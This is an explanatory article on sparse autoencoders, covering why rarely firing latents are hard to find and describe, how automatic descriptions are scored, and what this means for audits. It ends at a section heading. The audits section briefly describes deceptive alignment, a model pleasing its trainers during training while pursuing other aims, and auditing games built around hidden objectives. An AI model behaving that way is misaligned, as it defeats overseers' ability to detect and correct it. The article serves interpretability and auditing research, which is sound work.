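# Why rarely active internal features resist explanation, and what that means for audits of AI models

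## Features, firing rates and automatic descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes an output. Researchers try to identify the pieces of a language model's internal activity and say in plain words what each piece responds to. One motive is safety, since a model's internals might show something that tests of its answers missed. Since 2023 the field's main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity into thousands or millions of units. People could not read through that many, so a second language model writes a description of each. Many units are active only on a tiny fraction of text. Researchers disagree about whether these rarely active units are harder to find and describe than the rest and, if so, why.

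### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its context. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small, single-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

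The usual remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. An activation made of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the working hypothesis is that each feature, meaning a property the model itself represents, has its own direction in that space. The activation $\mathbf{x}$ is then roughly a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

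Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. There can be far more features than dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores its features in such directions. Because these directions overlap, features interfere with each other when they are active together, so the scheme works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

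An SAE tries to recover both the directions and the strengths from activations alone, with no labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and their version is close to the standard one. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max\left(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i\right)$$

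Each unit *i* has its own learned weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and offset $c_i$, and the maximum, a function known as ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of units, and each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is now a direction that the SAE has learned. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

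$$L = |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|\right)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with weight λ, so minimising the loss favours solutions in which a few units account for each activation and the rest are zero. The factor $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, the length of the decoder's vector for unit *i*, prevents the network from avoiding this penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each unit its own threshold and zeroes any value below it.

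The loss rewards units for helping to reconstruct activations with few units active, so whether a unit matches anything the model represents has to be checked separately. For that reason, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the learned units latents and keeps the word "feature" for the hypothesised properties of the model. Earlier papers, including the two from Anthropic, use "feature" for both. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But when they trained their one-layer model again from a different random start, both resulting dictionaries contained a latent for Arabic script, and the activations of the two latents had a correlation of 0.91. This is some evidence that the Arabic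 script latents correspond to something real.

An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary ($F$ above), and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, with widths from 16,000 to 1 million and L0 targets between 10 and 150.

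### Firing rates

A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero, or above some small threshold ε. Its firing rate is the share of tokens on which it does so. In the notation of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026):

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\left[|f_i(x)| \geq \epsilon\right]\right]$$

The average over *x* is an average over some particular body of text, and a firing rate means little until one knows which.

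The mean firing rate is L0 divided by the dictionary's width, *F*. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes this for two dictionaries trained with 64 active latents per token, whose mean rates are identical by construction. Some of the rarity of latents therefore comes from the researcher's choice of dictionary size. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 50 active at a time has a mean firing rate of 0.3%. Widening it to 524,288 latents while keeping 50 active lowers the mean to about one token in 10,500, even though the model is the same. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the mean is below one token in 110,000.

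Individual firing rates vary around the mean by so many powers of ten that researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. Bricken and colleagues published such histograms for all the dictionaries they trained on the first of their two models, and many had two humps. In one example the left hump was near 10⁻⁷ (one token in ten million) and the right near 10⁻⁵, with a hint of another peak at 10⁻³. The team called the right hump the "high density cluster", though they acknowledged that its density was very low in absolute terms. They informally judged almost every latent in it to be interpretable and almost none in the left hump, which they suspected was an artefact of training. In a comment printed with their paper, Neel Nanda described replicating the work on another one-layer model. He found that more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these shared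 a single encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired at once.

Lieberum and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B at six dictionary widths from 16,384 to 524,288, counting firings over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. As the dictionary widened, the peak and most of the mass moved towards lower rates, as the arithmetic would suggest, but a small cluster of extremely frequent latents stayed where it was. McDougall and colleagues later removed every latent with a firing rate above 10% by adding a penalty on frequent firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that typically 0.02 to 0.04% of a dictionary's latents fire on more than 90% of inputs, though in the worst dictionary 10% did.

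The cutoff for calling a latent "rare" is a convention. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts a latent as dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, excluded latents that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens and sorted the rest into bands. The benchmark scales its thresholds to the size of the SAE, so "low" meant under 0.1% for the Gemma dictionaries and under 0.012% for a set of dictionaries trained on Llama. A latent that fires on 0.05% of tokens would therefore count as low in the Gemma dictionaries but mid-range in the Llama ones.

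| Firing rate | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1,000,000 | Lower bound for a "dense" latent in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* |
| 10⁻³ | 10,000 | Upper bound of the low band for Gemma dictionaries in *ContextBench* |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | Main hump of interpretable latents in the example from Bricken and colleagues; the point below which *ContextBench* discards latents |
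| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | Hump of mostly uninterpretable latents in the same example |
| 0 | 0 | Dead latents |

A dead latent is one that never fires, which in practice means it did not fire in the sample tested. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. Better training can fix much of this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports up to 90% dead latents with no countermeasures, but only 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary after two changes to training. The encoder started as a transposed copy of the decoder, and an extra loss term trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed.

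The test can wrongly count very rare latents as dead. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million, even if its firings are independent of each other. The choice of text matters at least as much. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share fell to 5%. With 256-token passages from the Pile, a public collection of text that they considered closer to the training data, it was 1%.

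### Three meanings of "rare"

The term "rare feature" may refer to a concept that is rare in the world's text, a feature that the model seldom uses, or a latent with a low firing rate on the corpus somebody chose to scan.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied shows that a concept can be rare in a model's training text but common in much of the world. Hundreds of millions of people read Arabic script, yet it makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the Pile, the model's training data. How often the feature is active depends on what the model is used for. If the model were used only to answer letters in Arabic, the feature would be active almost constantly, even though the share of Arabic in the training text would still be 0.13%.

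The latent's firing rate again differs from the frequency of Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent's firing rate on the Pile cannot be much above 0.16%, and the true figure must be lower because the latent misses some Arabic. The share of fitting text on which a latent fires is called its sensitivity. This latent does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fires. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character in two, this latent usually fires only on the second half, and another fires on the first. Someone who looked only at the "al-" latent would think Arabic much rarer in the Pile than it is, and someone who tested the latents only on English novels might well record all of them as dead.

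The same thing happens at the scale of a single passage. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that one latent fired at more than fifty positions in one text and at none in another, and concludes that density is a property of a latent and a text together. Dictionary width also affects how often latents fire. Lieberum and colleagues describe how one latent in a narrow dictionary seems to split into several more specialised ones in a wider dictionary, so a common concept can be divided among latents that each fire rarely.

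### How a latent gets its description

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but unnamed. The procedure for naming them has changed little since 2023, and the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is a good one to follow because they published every step.

Paulo and colleagues first ran their 10 million tokens through the model and the SAE and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly. From these records, the pipeline collects examples for one latent at a time. Traditionally, these are the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this method with sampling across the whole range of strengths and found that the strongest examples give crisp descriptions that fit the weaker firings less well. Each example is 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed at the end.

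The explainer, a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B), receives forty such examples with instructions to state briefly what they have in common. One latent's examples included phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described this latent as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

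To score the description, a judge, also a language model, receives it along with passages that the explainer has not seen. The judge must identify the passages on which the latent fired, using only the description. The main tests used 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it did not, for every latent. The firing passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the range of firing strengths, so that a description could not score well by fitting only the strongest cases.

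The detection score sums up how well the judge did. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use the plain share of correct answers over *M* passages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{M}$$

Here *C* is the number of passages on which the judge's guess matches what the latent did. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) instead use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen firing passage above a randomly chosen silent one. With equal numbers of firing and silent passages, random guessing gives 0.5 on either version and a perfect description gives 1. Both scores also depend on the corpus and the sample of passages, just as a firing rate depends on the text used to measure it.

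Paulo and colleagues report a score of 0.95 for a latent described as responding to feminine pronouns and other signs of a female presence. A latent whose description amounts to nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts scored 0.68, which is reasonable for so vague a description. Another scored 0.6 because the explainer looked for a pattern in the text that activates the latent, and there is no simple one. The latent is easier to explain by its effect on the output, since switching it on makes the model produce words to do with reputation.

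In detection, the judge decides only whether a passage as a whole activates the latent. In fuzzing, a stricter method, the judge decides whether marks on particular tokens are in the right place. In the older simulation method, the judge predicts the latent's strength token by token. Detection scores agreed moderately well with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.59 across 81 descriptions. Detection is also cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents costs $200, and their figures imply that scoring them by detection, with 100 passages each, costs roughly $5,900.

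The procedure needs 140 examples of a latent firing, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the judge. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires only about 100 times in a scan of 10 million tokens. In the 131,000-latent dictionary, 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times in the whole scan.

### Probes, audits and the dispute over rarity

A probe is another way to read a model's activations, and it starts from the opposite end. The researcher picks a concept first, gathers examples labelled as having it or not, and trains a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. In the linear case the probe computes

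$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into a probability. That is nearly the formula for one latent in an SAE's encoder: a direction, an offset and a squashing function. What differs is where $\mathbf{w}$ comes from. A probe's direction comes from labels, so the researcher knows what the probe is meant to detect before training it, and can only build probes for concepts somebody has thought of. A latent's direction comes from the unlabelled activations, which means that it may pick up something nobody thought of, and that its meaning has to be worked out later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace probes back to studies of whether a layer's activations contain such things as syntactic categories or sentence length, and they urge care over what follows from finding information there. A successful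 probe shows that the information is present, and the model may still make no use of it.

An audit is a search of a model for hidden or harmful behaviour. Auditors can work from the outside, by questioning the model and studying its answers, or from the inside, with SAEs, probes and similar tools, and many do both. The argument for looking inside is that some failures are built to pass outside tests. Barez and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish during training while having other aims. One use McDougall and colleagues hope for their SAEs is in auditing games, where one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another tries to find it.

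Errors in the descriptions of latents carry over into any audit that relies on them, and there are four competing views about the latents that rarely fire. Some researchers blame a shortage of data, since a feature that appears once in a million tokens leaves few examples for training an SAE or writing an explanation. Others think many of these latents don't represent any single thing, so no description would fit them however much text an explainer read. It may also be that the latents are sound but the describing method is at fault, because a few dozen short excerpts and a one-sentence summary capture poorly what they respond to. And some evidence, including a slight tendency for less frequent latents in the Gemma 3 dictionaries to score better, suggests that rarity poses no special problem and that frequent latents are harder to describe. Auditors most need to know whether the mechanisms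 that make a model misbehave are among the features that current methods fail to describe.

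## The view that dictionaries see too few examples of rare features

An SAE learns only from the activations it is trained on. If a feature is present on one token in ten million, a training run of a billion tokens contains about a hundred examples of it, each mixed in with whatever else the model was representing at that point. Giving the feature a latent would improve the reconstruction of those hundred tokens, but the same latent could improve many more if it represented a common feature instead. On this view, rare features differ from common ones only in how often they occur. The model represents them just as cleanly, and they would appear in the dictionary if researchers trained wider SAEs on more text or made better use of the text they had.

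If that is right, the concepts missing from a dictionary should mostly be those that rarely appear in text, and a bigger dictionary should include rarer ones. Training the dictionary on more text about a neglected topic should also produce latents for it.

### Which concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts in the three dictionaries they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict, since "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" failed and the same phrase with "especially" in place of "such as" just passed.

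Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their 34-million-latent dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently has information about the other boroughs that has no dedicated latent in the dictionary.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what determines whether a concept gets a latent. It took 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each word occurs in text resembling the SAE's training data. The count is crude, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb, but nearly all the elements that appear often in the text had a latent, and those that appear rarely or not at all had none.

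For each dictionary there is a frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent. In all three, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. The smallest had a million latents, nearly all of them alive, and its threshold was slightly below one mention in a million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves approximately coincided.

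By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens calls for a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If only 35% of latents survived training, as in the 34-million dictionary, the full width would have to be nearly three billion. The amount of text depends on how many times training must show a concept before a latent forms. If 1,000 times is enough, the run needs

$$1{,}000 \times 10^{9} = 10^{12}$$

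tokens, or a trillion. Google trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 524,288 latents on 8 billion. The dictionary would also be enormous compared with the model. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and each latent needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector of that length, so a billion latents would take about 4.6 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the model has.

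A thousand examples may be too few for an SAE to learn a feature reliably. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, starting from different random weights each time. They then paired latents from different runs and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.51 for latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens, 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million, and 0.96 for the most frequent group. If those rates held throughout training, each latent in the rarest group fired between 50 and 1,200 times, and each latent in the 0.84 group fired at least 27,000 times. These results fit a shortage of examples, but they would also fit the idea that the rarest latents don't represent anything in particular,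 in which case training on more text would not make their directions agree more across runs.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can reach good reconstruction and good scores on downstream tests with much less data than researchers now use, but needs more data to learn the same features reliably from run to run. One likely reason is that common features dominate any average over tokens, so the usual scores can level off while the rare latents are still changing.

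The frequency threshold depends as much on the number of latents as on the number of examples. An SAE with 12 million latents gains little from using one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, however much data it is trained on. Song and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data. They created 800 true features in ten equal clusters, set the clusters' frequencies by Zipf's law (the second cluster half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on), and trained a dictionary of just 80 latents. Each cluster's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 of the 80 latents and the least common gets one or two, although each contains 80 features. Even with more data, a dictionary of the same width would have left most of the rare features without a latent.

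### The dark matter estimate

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, tried to estimate how many features they had missed. In the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, he put the number found at 13 million, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Combined with the threshold rule, this implies a dictionary with over a billion alive latents.

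Olah called these unseen features a kind of dark matter. He thought they might be the great majority of a model's features, though each would be less important because it comes up so rarely. That leaves open whether rare features matter for safety. He also thought some might record memorised passages of text, which would make them numerous and extremely sparse. He wrote that features rarer than some level might be impossible to find in practice without a much more efficient form of dictionary learning.

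Olah offered the estimate as a rough argument. It assumes that any model able to accurately describe a coffee shop has a feature for that shop, but a model could store the same information in other ways.

### Why rare features are learned slowly

Rare features have fewer examples, and the way SAEs are trained puts them at a further disadvantage. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) worked out the size of this training effect in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*.

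Take a single feature with true direction $\mathbf{d}^*$, present on a share $\rho$ of tokens, and suppose that its latent fires exactly when the feature is present. On all other tokens the latent is silent, so changing its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ makes no difference to the loss, and the gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, the gradient is therefore

$$\rho\,(\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{d}^*)$$

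and under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the error after time *t* is

$$\mathbf{d}(t) - \mathbf{d}^* = e^{-\eta\rho t}\,\big(\mathbf{d}(0) - \mathbf{d}^*\big)$$

A feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to lose the same fraction of its error.

Suppose the frequencies of *K* features follow a Zipf law, with the *i*-th most common feature present on a share $\rho_i = c\,i^{-\alpha}$ of tokens. The most common feature is then $K^{\alpha}$ times as frequent as the rarest. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the slowest direction in the decoder takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long to learn as the fastest. The gap can be larger if some features tend to occur together. With *K* = 16,384 and α = 1, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long.

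Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A rare feature's gradients are usually zero, so their typical size is small and dividing by it speeds up learning. But the typical size shrinks only with the square root of $\rho$, so learning speed is still proportional to $\rho/\sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{\rho}$. The ratio becomes at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, or 128 in the example. If the fastest direction settled in 1,000 training steps, the slowest would need at least 128,000 with Adam and over 16 million without it. The Adam ratio grows with the dictionary, reaching about 3,500 for 12 million latents and the same α.

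These results are idealised. The calculation for Adam assumes that the true firings are known and that Adam's estimate of gradient size stays fixed at its value near the solution. In a real SAE the encoder is learning at the same time, and a latent whose direction is still wrong will also fire on the wrong tokens. The choice of α = 1 is realistic, however. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) fitted a curve to the firing rates of latents in published SAEs and found that frequency was proportional to 1/(*i* + 6.8), which is an exponent of about 1.0 with an offset that flattens the top of the distribution. With that offset, the two ratios for 16,384 latents fall to about 2,100 and 46. The rarest latents fired even less than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests a feedback loop in which a latent that gets few updates becomes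 less useful, fires less and eventually stops firing.

Vafaii and colleagues change the learning rule so that a feature's frequency cancels out. Their method uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to data rather than by how far the weights move. Changing a rare latent's direction affects few data points, so it counts as a small step, and the rule allows a larger move. In the single-feature case, this amounts to dividing the gradient by $\rho$, so every direction learns at the same rate. The cancellation is exact only if the method's running estimate of how often latents fire, alone and together, matches the current batch.

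### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say how many rare ones a dictionary has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from features chosen in advance. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. Like SAEs, the benchmark is built on the assumption that features are directions. An SAE that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real model, though passing doesn't guarantee success.

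Vafaii and colleagues gave each method 16,384 latents, one for every true feature, and about 200 million samples. They measured how well the matching latents detected the rarest quarter of features. The score, F1, combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Their own method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with an iterative procedure that starts with a guess about which latents are present in an activation and revises it over many steps, with overlapping latents suppressing each other.

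| Method | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK (keeps the largest values across a whole batch) | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input) | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.524 | 149 | – |
| Iterative inference, decoder trained with Adam | 0.726 | 570 | – |
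| Matching pursuit (chooses latents one at a time) | 0.824 | 2 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | <1 | – |

The standard SAEs did badly on features that are hardly rare compared with concepts in language. The least frequent feature in the benchmark has a base firing probability of 0.0005, so it occurs about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. A concept at the threshold of the 34-million-latent dictionary is about 6,000 times rarer. The SAEs in the table were trained on plenty of examples and still missed many of the features. This counts against the simplest version of the view, that SAEs miss rare features because the training data contains too few examples of them.

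Slow learning is part of the explanation. The iterative method trained with Adam revises its estimates for each input, as BeFOND does, but learns its decoder in the ordinary way. It scored 0.726 to BeFOND's 0.952, though the comparison is loose because the Adam-trained method also had more latents active at a time. In another test, BeFOND reached 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, more than versions with ordinary gradients reached after 100,000, although Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately.

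Overlap between features matters too. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two features' directions overlap, an encoder that takes one weighted sum per latent, as most SAEs do, cannot in general compute the exact probability that a feature is present. That probability depends on what else could explain the same activation. For example, wet grass is evidence that a sprinkler was on, but much weaker evidence if the roof is also wet, since rain would account for both.

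The last column shows how much ordinary SAEs can gain without a new learning rule. The retuned versions used different sparsity levels and extra measures to prevent dead latents. JumpReLU's dead latents fell from about 8,000 to 367, and its score on the rarest quarter nearly quadrupled. Each retuned result comes from a single training run.

Dead latents also affect the frequency threshold, because it depends on the number of live latents. If all 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary had survived, the rule would put its threshold near one mention in 34 million tokens instead of one in 12 million. Latents also die for reasons unrelated to scarce data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that with identical settings almost no latents died on GPT-2, while over 70% died on AlphaFold3, a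 model that predicts protein structure. They trace this to dimensions of the activation whose average value is large compared with how much it varies. Latents that start out pointing away from the average activation get a negative input on every token and never fire. The ratio of the average's size to the variation predicted the initial death rate across 454 combinations of model and layer, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead attributes the deaths to overlap between latents' directions, which lets a few latents dominate, and proposes penalising latents more heavily the more often they have been firing.

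### Results on a real model

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary of 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens and compared it with the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width, which was trained on 8 billion. One test measures how well a single latent can do each of 113 classification tasks. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's average accuracy of 0.774 after about 6 million tokens and finished at 0.789. The other test measures how well editing latents can change one attribute of an entity while leaving its other attributes the same. BeFOND scored 0.827 and Gemma Scope scored 0.756. BeFOND also kept improving as the dictionary widened. Its single-latent accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points between 16,384 and 524,288 latents, three times the gain of the ordinary SAEs that the team trained for comparison.

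Neither test sorts concepts by frequency, so the Gemma results don't show that the method recovers rare features in a real model. We would expect the rise with width if the added latents were capturing rarer things, but other improvements could also produce it. A better learning rule can extract more from each example, but it can't help when the data contains no examples. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 million.

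### More text on a chosen topic

Choosing a topic and training on text about it takes less data than collecting a trillion tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this approach to train what they call specialised SAEs. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and used a search system to find similar passages in a large collection of web text, ending up with 13.9 million tokens. They then continued training an existing 16,384-latent dictionary on those passages and, for comparison, a separate copy on the whole collection.

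To measure coverage, they listed the ten words that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output, then checked what share of the words in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a clearly larger share of the rare words, many of them physics terms. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a word without representing the concept it names.

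Their best-known numbers come from a different experiment. They took a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, and removed latents that carried information about gender. Accuracy on the group it classified worst, such as male nurses, started at 24.4%. Removing latents from a general SAE raised it to 76.0%, and removing them from an SAE specialised on biographies raised it to 88.5%. When the researchers retrained the classifier after the removal, the gap nearly disappeared, with 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialised one. The advantage lasted through retraining only when they had first cut both dictionaries to an eighth of their width, which gave 57.1% and 88.5%. Gender is hardly a rare concept in biographies, so the experiment is better evidence for the benefit of devoting a limited number of latents to relevant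 text than for any claim about rarity.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which favours common features. Their alternative, for *N* examples with losses $L_i$, is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When *t* is large, the worst-reconstructed examples dominate the sum, so training pushes the SAE to reconstruct them better. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, this reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, the descriptions of latents in the specialised SAE trained with the new objective were also better at predicting when those latents fired. A specialised SAE with ordinary training covered more rare words than the baseline, but its latents' descriptions were no better. An SAE can have a latent that is still badly described,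 which is a problem with the describing method.

Anthropic's September 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported that even the 34-million-latent Sonnet dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the most useful latent for recognising harmful prompts was one about modifying pathogens. The note gives no counts or scores. It explains that the team focused on one topic because covering every feature in a layer might take more computing power than training the model did.

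*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) builds on the idea of adapting existing SAEs to new domains. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that interpretability research should give up on ever-larger general dictionaries in favour of domain-specific ones. Its SAEs for medical text learned features that were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope. It also concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, which is a strong claim given how much of London the 34-million-latent dictionary missed.

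All of these methods require someone to choose the topic. Muhamed and colleagues list dependence on the starting examples as a limitation, which is serious for anyone searching a model for behaviour they haven't thought of.

### Concepts spread over several latents

A dictionary can capture information without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Their study would still have counted the city as absent, because the rater was looking for one description that singled it out. Some of the missing London boroughs may be present in this way. Olah's estimate also shrinks if models combine features, since a hundred features for kinds of place and a hundred for neighbourhoods can pick out 10,000 combinations, although these wouldn't distinguish two coffee shops on the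 same street.

Composition alone could produce the frequency threshold. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that an SAE can reduce its number of active latents by giving a frequent combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent, even when the model represents colour and shape separately. This reduces the number enough to justify using a latent only if the combination is common. A common city might therefore get its own latent while an obscure one does not, although the model represents both as combinations. The threshold would then reflect how the SAE allocates its latents, and many of the "missing" features would never have existed in the model as separate features.

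Widening a dictionary splits existing concepts into more latents as well as adding missing ones. One San Francisco latent in the smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides direct evidence that groups of latents capture concepts better than single latents do. It compared latents from image models with attributes that people had labelled, such as the colour of a bird's underparts. Matching each attribute to a set of complementary latents consistently beat matching it to one. But none of the four images the method retrieved for the rare attribute "purple underparts" had it. Anthropic's July notes report signs that several latents together cover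 broad topics such as brain science, but the researchers weren't sure that this explained all the gaps in when the latents fired. They couldn't run the test for the Golden Gate Bridge because about 20 million tokens of text contained too few mentions of it.

Combining latents doesn't recover everything either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on a vision model's original representation recognised image classes with an F1 of 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with a ReLU SAE. The comparison isn't quite fair because the classifier's training made more use of labels, but the gap is large. The composition argument therefore explains some of what seems to be missing from dictionaries, and it accounts for obscure cities better than for image classes that a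 simple classifier finds easily.

### Rare for the SAE or rare for the model

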